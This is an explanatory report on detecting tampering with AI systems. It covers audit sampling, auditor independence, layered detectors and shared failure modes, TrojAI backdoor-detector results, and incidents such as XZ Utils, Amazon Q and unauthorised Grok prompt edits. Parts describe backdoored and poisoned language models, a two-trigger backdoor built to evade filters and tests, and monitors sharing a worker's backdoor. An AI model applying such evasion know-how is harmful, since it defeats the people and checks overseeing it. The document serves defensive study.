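Logs are easier to read, but a large service produces too many for people to go through, so a language model can read them instead. Alamdari and colleagues found that language models became less accurate at spotting broken rules as the number of rules grew and as related events moved further apart in the log. They had the model only label events, such as "payment confirmed", and used a fixed procedure to check the order. Small models used this way matched or beat the best language models working alone.

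Auditors have to choose which parts of the system to examine. Suppose a developer runs 40 versions of its models, someone has put a backdoor in one, and the auditors pick ten at random. They have a one in four chance of picking the altered version. If their methods would find half of all backdoors, the chance of finding this one is about one in eight.

Auditors can improve their odds of finding tampering by starting with the versions that an attacker would most want to alter, such as one made for a government customer, or those that the fewest people check. But an insider who can predict which versions will be audited can tamper with something else, so auditors should choose some at random.

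Outside suppliers also make a system harder to audit. Owotogbe, Nasiri and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Meta-Requirements for AI Robustness Auditing*, drew up 43 audit requirements from 74 publications and asked 128 practitioners to comment. The comments led them to add one about components that outside companies control. For example, the hospital's auditors have to rely on the supplier's auditors to check how the model it rents was trained, and a third company's adapter might fall outside both audits.

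### Who pays and who may publish

In most cases, developers decide whether to have an outside assessment. Brundage and colleagues report that developers and evaluators nearly always work under confidential contracts negotiated case by case. These contracts let a developer influence what evaluators examine, when they examine it and what they publish. Evaluators also depend on the developer's goodwill for future access, and some depend on the developer for money. This gives them a reason not to press for logs that the developer would rather not show.

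Financial auditing had the same problem. Auditors who earned much of their income from a few large clients failed to stop the frauds at Enron and Wirecard. Brundage and colleagues want AI auditors to disclose their financial ties, and staff to wait before moving between an auditor and a company it audits. From level 3 upwards, someone other than the audited company would have to fund the audit. If a company refuses access without a good reason, they want auditors to draw unfavourable conclusions, as financial auditors may do. Some of these researchers work for organisations that assess AI systems and would benefit from more audits, but the rules would also restrict their employers.

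Auditors can be useful even if a developer won't publish everything. METR has read the unredacted version of a developer's safety document and commented publicly on whether the redactions were reasonable.

### How often do audits uncover fraud?

Tampering by an insider resembles fraud by an employee. The 2024 survey by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners covered 1,921 fraud cases that its members had investigated. Of these, 43% first came to light through a tip and only 3% through an external audit. More than half of the tips came from employees.

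The comparison is a little unfair to auditors. A financial audit is meant to establish whether a company's accounts are broadly right, and many thefts are too small to affect that. Audits usually happen once a year, so a colleague often has the chance to report a fraud first. The survey also leaves out undiscovered frauds and those that people decided not to attempt because they expected an audit.

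For AI systems, the figures are most relevant to tampering that several people know about. An executive who wanted to train a secret loyalty into a model would probably need engineers to do it, and any of them could report it. Brundage and colleagues recommend protected channels for such reports, and rewards for reporting theft or hidden computing. But if an outsider puts poisoned documents on the web, nobody at the developer will have seen it happen, so there may be no one to give a tip.

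### What the law asks auditors to look for

An audit required by law might not include a search for tampering. New York City, for example, requires bias audits of software that helps employers make hiring decisions. Suppose someone has planted a backdoor that approves any applicant whose CV contains a certain phrase. If hardly anyone uses the phrase, the figures for each group of applicants will look the same as before, and the software will pass.

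Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk systems to be accurate, robust and secure. Where appropriate, providers should take measures to prevent and detect attacks, including the poisoning of training data and ready-made models. Owotogbe and colleagues note that a provider who breaches its obligations can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But the duty falls on the provider, and Article 15 does not itself require an outside auditor to check for poisoning.

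Illinois's SB 315 introduces audit duties from 2028. How well these audits detect tampering will depend on whether auditors have to examine training data, weights and records of changes. If they only check that a developer followed its own safety procedures, a developer with a backdoored model could pass. California's registry might help customers find a qualified auditor, but that auditor can still accept a narrow assignment. Alamdari and colleagues, citing earlier research, warn that compulsory audits may produce only superficial compliance if standards and enforcement are weak.

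An audit of a company's internal controls could establish that the company followed its own approval rules, but not that its training data had not been poisoned. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed a White House accord on AI. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it.

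## Do several layers catch what one layer misses?

Several detectors can together catch far more than any one of them, provided they don't all fail for the same reason. Suppose the hospital has three detectors and each catches 70% of tampering. If their failures are independent, the chance that all three miss a change is

0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.027

Together they miss 2.7% of tampering, compared with 30% for one detector alone.

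Now suppose that in 10% of cases a single cause, such as a stolen administrator password, disables all three. The detectors then miss all of those cases and 2.7% of the rest:

0.1 + 0.9 × 0.027 ≈ 0.124

The hospital's three detectors now miss about 12.4%. A fourth detector of the same quality would cut this to 10.7%, and no number of extra detectors could get it below 10%. Halving the chance of the shared failure, to 5%, would cut it to 7.6%. The hospital would gain more by making its three detectors less dependent on one another than by buying a fourth.

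False alarms add up too. If each of the three detectors wrongly flags 1% of harmless changes, and staff investigate every alarm, the combined false alarm rate is 1 − 0.99³, or about 3%. Tampering is so rare that most alarms are already false, so tripling the false ones gives staff much more to investigate. Staff could instead act only when at least two detectors agree. If the detectors are independent, this rule catches about 78% of tampering with a false alarm rate of about 0.03%, both better than a single detector achieves. But it misses about 22% of tampering, eight times as much as investigating every alarm would.

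### What the layers have in common

An AI system's detectors can share a weakness in several ways:

- **One administrator account.** If the same account can replace the model file, edit the list of approved hashes and switch off server monitoring, one stolen password defeats all three controls.
- **One log store.** The anomaly detector and the auditors may both depend on the same records. Anyone who can stop or edit the recording blinds both.
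- **One supplier.** If the same company provides the model, the serving software and the monitoring tool, an intruder in its release process could alter all of them.
- **One base model as both worker and monitor.** Some operators have one language model check another's work. If both come from the same poisoned base model, both may have the same backdoor. The monitor reads what the worker reads, so a trigger in the worker's input reaches the monitor as well.

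The hospital could use a monitor from a different developer. This would remove many shared weaknesses but perhaps not all, because developers collect much of their training text from the same public web, so one set of poisoned documents might reach both models.

A careful attacker can also cause several layers to fail together. Banerjee and Aarne recommend four layers of defence: securing the computers used to build and run models, auditing the training data, examining the finished model, and monitoring what it does in use. In the attack they imagine for 2028, foreign agents study the developer's data filters and write poisoned data that gets past them. The agents can also make the backdoor require two triggers, one of which never occurs in the developer's tests, and they keep the number of planted flaws within the normal range. This plan defeats the data filters, the tests and the checks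 for an unusual number of flaws, even though these defences work in quite different ways. Detection rates measured separately, against attackers who had only one detector to beat, would make the combination look much safer than it is.

### Combining detectors in TrojAI

IARPA's TrojAI programme provides the best data on combining backdoor detectors. Reese and colleagues used results from its first nine rounds, in which each detector estimated the probability that each model contained a backdoor. They fitted two formulas that combined the estimates for each model into one, and scored the results by cross-entropy loss, which penalises confident mistakes most heavily. Lower scores are better, and a detector that assigns 50% to every model scores 0.69.

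On the models used to fit the formulas, one of the two combinations had the best score in all nine rounds. On models held back from the fitting, a combination had the best score in only five rounds, and a single detector did in the other four. In two of those four, one of the combinations scored worse than 0.69, so staff would have done better to ignore it. The formulas were partly fitted to quirks of the first set of models.

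Reese and colleagues also blame the similarity of the detectors. The average correlation between two detectors' answers was between 0.68 and 0.87, depending on the round, where 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. Some of this correlation is harmless, because two good detectors agree whenever both are right, but the detectors also made the same mistakes. In most rounds, at least half of the teams' best detectors were wrong about each of a group of clean models that made up between 4% and 14% of the total. In one round, half of these models had been trained on the same one of 11 datasets. Requiring two detectors to agree before raising an alarm would not get rid of false alarms like these.

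In a second experiment, on two of the nine rounds, the researchers combined detectors with a random forest, which averages the answers of many small decision trees. These are the scores on models that they had held back:

| Detectors in the combination | Road signs (round 3) | Product reviews (round 6) |
|---|---|---|
| All that qualified | 0.148 (17 detectors) | 0.203 (7 detectors) |
| A small selection from different teams | 0.149 (5 detectors) | 0.218 (4 detectors) |
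| Best single team's detectors | 0.233 | 0.280 |
| Worst single team's detectors | 0.380 | 0.329 |

Five detectors from three teams did nearly as well as all 17, and much better than any one team's detectors. On product reviews, the random forest also beat the best single detector, which had scored 0.296 and beaten both earlier formulas. Variety therefore seems to matter more than the number of detectors, if the method of combining their answers is sound.

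These experiments tested variety within only one layer. Every detector examined a finished model, and none had access to server logs or release records. The best available evidence on how quite different kinds of control work together comes from real incidents.

### SolarWinds

In 2020, the American company SolarWinds sent customers an update to Orion, its network management software. Intruders had added a backdoor to the update. It had SolarWinds' valid digital signature, so checking the signature gave customers no reason to reject it. FireEye, a security company that used Orion, found that the malicious code stayed dormant for up to two weeks after installation, so a customer who tested the update for a few days would have seen nothing unusual. The code then disguised its messages to the intruders as normal Orion traffic, which made them hard for a network monitor to detect.

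FireEye caught the intruders in a different way. The intruders had an employee's username and password but needed a phone for the second step of the login, so they registered one in the employee's name. According to press reports recounted in r-dube's *FireEye Breach Discovery* (2021), FireEye's systems automatically alerted the employee and the security team. The employee said the phone belonged to someone else. In Dark Reading's *FireEye's Mandia*, FireEye's chief executive, Kevin Mandia, calls this a "severity-zero alert", so staff could easily have ignored it.

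FireEye then had almost 100 experienced people investigate how the intruders had got in, according to r-dube's *FireEye news* (2021). ASIS, an association of security professionals, reports that the investigators traced the earliest compromise to a system connected to Orion in spring 2020. The Star's *FireEye stumbled across SolarWinds breach while probing own hack* (2020) dates the discovery to December, so the intruders had probably been inside for at least six months.

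Another security company, Volexity, had come close to finding the compromise earlier. While investigating a break-in at a think tank, it suspected the machine that ran SolarWinds' software. But it could not establish how the intruders had used that machine, SecurityWeek reports, so it could not report the problem to SolarWinds.

FireEye also said that the intruders' malware could shut down up to 50 security programs, though it is unclear whether the Orion backdoor itself could do this. Programs on a computer that malware can switch off share a weakness, even if they detect threats in different ways. The phone alert came from the login system, which the doctored update had not altered.

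### XZ Utils

The backdoor in XZ Utils, a compression program, took more than two years to prepare. In 2021 one unpaid volunteer, Lasse Collin, maintained the program. According to *Timeline of the xz open source attack* (2024), someone using the name Jia Tan began sending him useful improvements that October. Other accounts, probably fake, complained that Collin was too slow and pressed him to share control. By the end of 2022, Jia Tan could change the code directly.

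In February 2024, Jia Tan added a backdoor that would have let an attacker run any command on certain Linux servers without logging in. It got past several controls:

- **Code review.** Most of the backdoor was in binary files that looked like test data. The project had long told people not to expect readable source code for such files.
- **The public repository.** Freund (2024), in *backdoor in upstream xz/liblzma leading to ssh server compromise*, explained that the script that activated the backdoor was only in the archives that Linux distributors download, so people who read the code in the repository could not see it.
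- **Signatures.** Jia Tan signed the archives, as Collin confirms under his username in *xz backdoor* (Larhzu, 2024).
- **Automated tests.** A Linux distributor's tests began to report memory errors on 4 March. On 8 March Jia Tan published a supposed fix, which was a distraction, and the next day replaced the backdoor with a version meant to avoid the errors.

These look like four layers, but Jia Tan had a hand in all of them.

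Andres Freund, the Microsoft engineer who found the backdoor, was measuring software speed and wanted little else running on his test machine. He noticed that failed logins were slow and used a surprising amount of processor time. He traced that time to code from XZ Utils and remembered an odd memory error from a few weeks before. He wrote in a comment on LWN's *A backdoor in xz* (2024) that the discovery "required a lot of coincidences".

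He made it on 28 March, 33 days after the first doctored release. LWN's *Free software's not-so-eXZellent adventure* reports that the backdoor had by then reached openSUSE Tumbleweed, a version of Linux that gets new software quickly, and some test versions of Linux, but that apparently nobody had used the backdoor yet.

The distributor's staff had only the memory errors. Freund noticed a memory error and the slow logins, and traced both to the same program. The two weak signals were enough because one person saw both. If the hospital's security team sees an unexpected login to the model server and its doctors notice odd answers the same week, neither group may think much of it unless they tell each other.

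### Amazon Q

Amazon Q is an AI coding assistant that programmers can add to the code editor Visual Studio Code as an extension. In July 2025, Amazon Web Services (AWS) disclosed that someone had put malicious code in the extension. According to AWS's *Security Update for Amazon Q Developer Extension for Visual Studio Code* (2025), the attacker used an access token that had wider permissions than it needed. The token let the attacker add code to the extension's public repository, and AWS's software automatically included that code in version 1.84.0.

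The malicious code targeted the part of Amazon Q that runs commands on the programmer's computer. It reached customers but failed to run because of a syntax error, not because a security control stopped it.

Outside security researchers told AWS about the change, according to the first version of AWS's bulletin. BeyondMachines' *Amazon Q Developer Extension for VS Code compromised* reports that the attacker also contacted the news outlet 404 Media to expose what they called Amazon's "AI security theater". The bulletin doesn't date the change or the release, so it can't show how long the code went unnoticed.

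The first version of the bulletin described an attempted modification that had not affected any users. Two days later, AWS said the code had gone out with the extension. Early company statements about tampering can therefore be wrong, even when nobody is trying to mislead.

AWS also published the hash of version 1.84.0 so that customers could identify it. Before the disclosure, a customer who checked the extension against that hash would have found a match, because AWS itself had released the altered version.

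### Three changes to Grok

People outside xAI noticed problems with Grok's system prompt three times in 2025. In February, users found an instruction telling Grok to ignore sources that accused Elon Musk or Donald Trump of spreading misinformation. xAI blamed an unauthorised change.

The May change is the best documented. In a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout*, xAI said someone had altered the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. so that Grok gave a specific response on a political topic. That person bypassed xAI's code review. Grok then brought up false claims about violence against white South Africans in unrelated conversations. Users of X, the social network where Grok posts, noticed quickly, and Grok seemed normal again the next day, according to *xAI blames unnamed unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white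 genocide into conversations*.

xAI promised extra checks to stop employees changing the prompt without review, and began publishing Grok's system prompts. Publication adds a layer that doesn't depend on xAI's own staff, since anyone can read the prompt and object. But readers can't tell whether the live service is using the published version. An automatic comparison between the live prompt and the last approved one would have raised an alarm in May within minutes, if the same employee couldn't also switch it off.

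In July, xAI reversed further changes to Grok's prompt after Grok gave racist answers, as The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) reports. It is unclear whether anyone had approved those changes. If someone had, the changes were a bad decision rather than tampering, and a check for unauthorised edits would not have caught them.

### Who notices, and how soon

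As far as public accounts show, someone outside the organisation responsible for the altered product noticed first in each of these cases. A customer exposed the SolarWinds backdoor, an engineer at another company found the one in XZ Utils, outside researchers reported the Amazon Q change, and the public noticed Grok's answers. Most of them first noticed a symptom, such as an unfamiliar phone, a busy processor or an odd reply, which someone then traced to the altered code or instructions.

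The preventive controls in these cases mostly depended on a single release process, and whoever had influence over that process got past them together. Signs from outside the process exposed the tampering. This pattern is expected if controls that share a cause of failure tend to fail together, although a handful of cases can't confirm it.

How quickly tampering is discovered seems to depend on how visible its effects are. Grok's odd answers appeared in public, and people noticed them within a day. The attackers designed the Orion backdoor to avoid visible effects, and it went undetected for months.

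Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) covers a larger group of incidents, but only intrusions that Mandiant itself investigated in 2025. Few of these can have involved tampering with an AI system. The victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of cases, up from 43% a year earlier. An outside organisation first alerted them in 34%, and the attacker did in the other 14%, usually to demand a ransom. Someone who has secretly altered a model has no reason to announce it, and if the cases that attackers announced are excluded, outside organisations gave the first alert in about 40% of the rest.

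longform.social, summarising the same research, gives a median time to discovery of nine days when the victim found the intrusion and 25 days when an outsider did, compared with 14 days overall. This doesn't show that outsiders are slower at detecting intrusions. They mostly report the ones that the victim's own staff have already had weeks to find.

Mandiant also gives a median of 122 days for cases involving North Korean IT workers, who get jobs at foreign companies under false identities. These workers are probably the closest match in its data to an insider who tampers with a model, because their access is legitimate and they want to keep it.

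### The cases nobody noticed

All these figures leave out undiscovered tampering. A backdoor like the one in XZ Utils, but without the slow logins that exposed it, might still be in use somewhere. The recorded discovery times are therefore too short, because the longest-lasting cases aren't in the data yet.

The well-known cases also leave out suspicious changes that companies caught before release, because companies usually have no reason to publish them. Owners may therefore detect much more tampering than these cases suggest, and outsiders may be less important to detection. The cases show how layers can fail together, but they can't be used to estimate how often this happens.

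An owner with two detectors can estimate how many unauthorised changes both miss, with a method biologists use to count fish. Suppose one detector has found 20 unauthorised changes and the other has found 15, including 10 that the first also found. The second detector caught half of the changes that the first one caught. If the two are independent, the second probably catches about half of all unauthorised changes, so its 15 are about half of a total of 30. Together the detectors found 25, which leaves about five that neither found. If they tend to miss the same changes, the number missed is higher.

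This might work for careless edits to a system prompt, which are fairly common. Deliberate tampering is too rare for it, so the owner would have to plant harmless changes and see how many the staff find. Banerjee and Aarne want the US government to organise such exercises for the most advanced models, in which intelligence staff would try to break into developers' systems and private companies would try to poison the developers' models. These exercises would measure how well all the layers work together against a deliberate attacker, which nobody seems to have done for an AI system.

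### Which detection suits which tampering

The table below compares eight kinds of tampering with five kinds of detection. The ratings are rough judgements from the evidence on each method, not measured rates. They assume the owner maintains all the detectors and the attacker can't access any of them. "Signed hashes" means a manifest that covers the model files, system prompt and serving configuration. "Comparing answers" means testing a service against its own earlier answers or a published model.

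Layers help most against the changes in the first and second rows, because an unauthorised change to a model file or system prompt leaves traces in several unrelated places and an attacker has to defeat several detectors separately. They help least against poisoned training data. The developer unknowingly signs the poisoned model, its behaviour doesn't change after deployment, and nobody breaks into a server. The hospital could have four of the five kinds of detection and still depend entirely on the backdoor scan.

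| Tampering | Signed hashes | Comparing answers | Server monitoring | Backdoor scan | Audit trail held elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone replaces the model file after its developer signed it | Likely | Possible | Likely | Possible | Likely |
| Someone edits the system prompt without approval | Likely | Likely | Likely | Unlikely | Likely |
| An intruder alters the running copy in memory | Unlikely | Possible | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
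| Altered serving software sends only requests with a trigger to a doctored model | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| Someone plants a false record in the assistant's memory | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible |
| A supplier provides a doctored adapter and signs it | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
| An insider adds a backdoor through the usual release process | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Possible |
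| An outsider poisons the training data | Unlikely | Unlikely | Unlikely | Possible | Unlikely |
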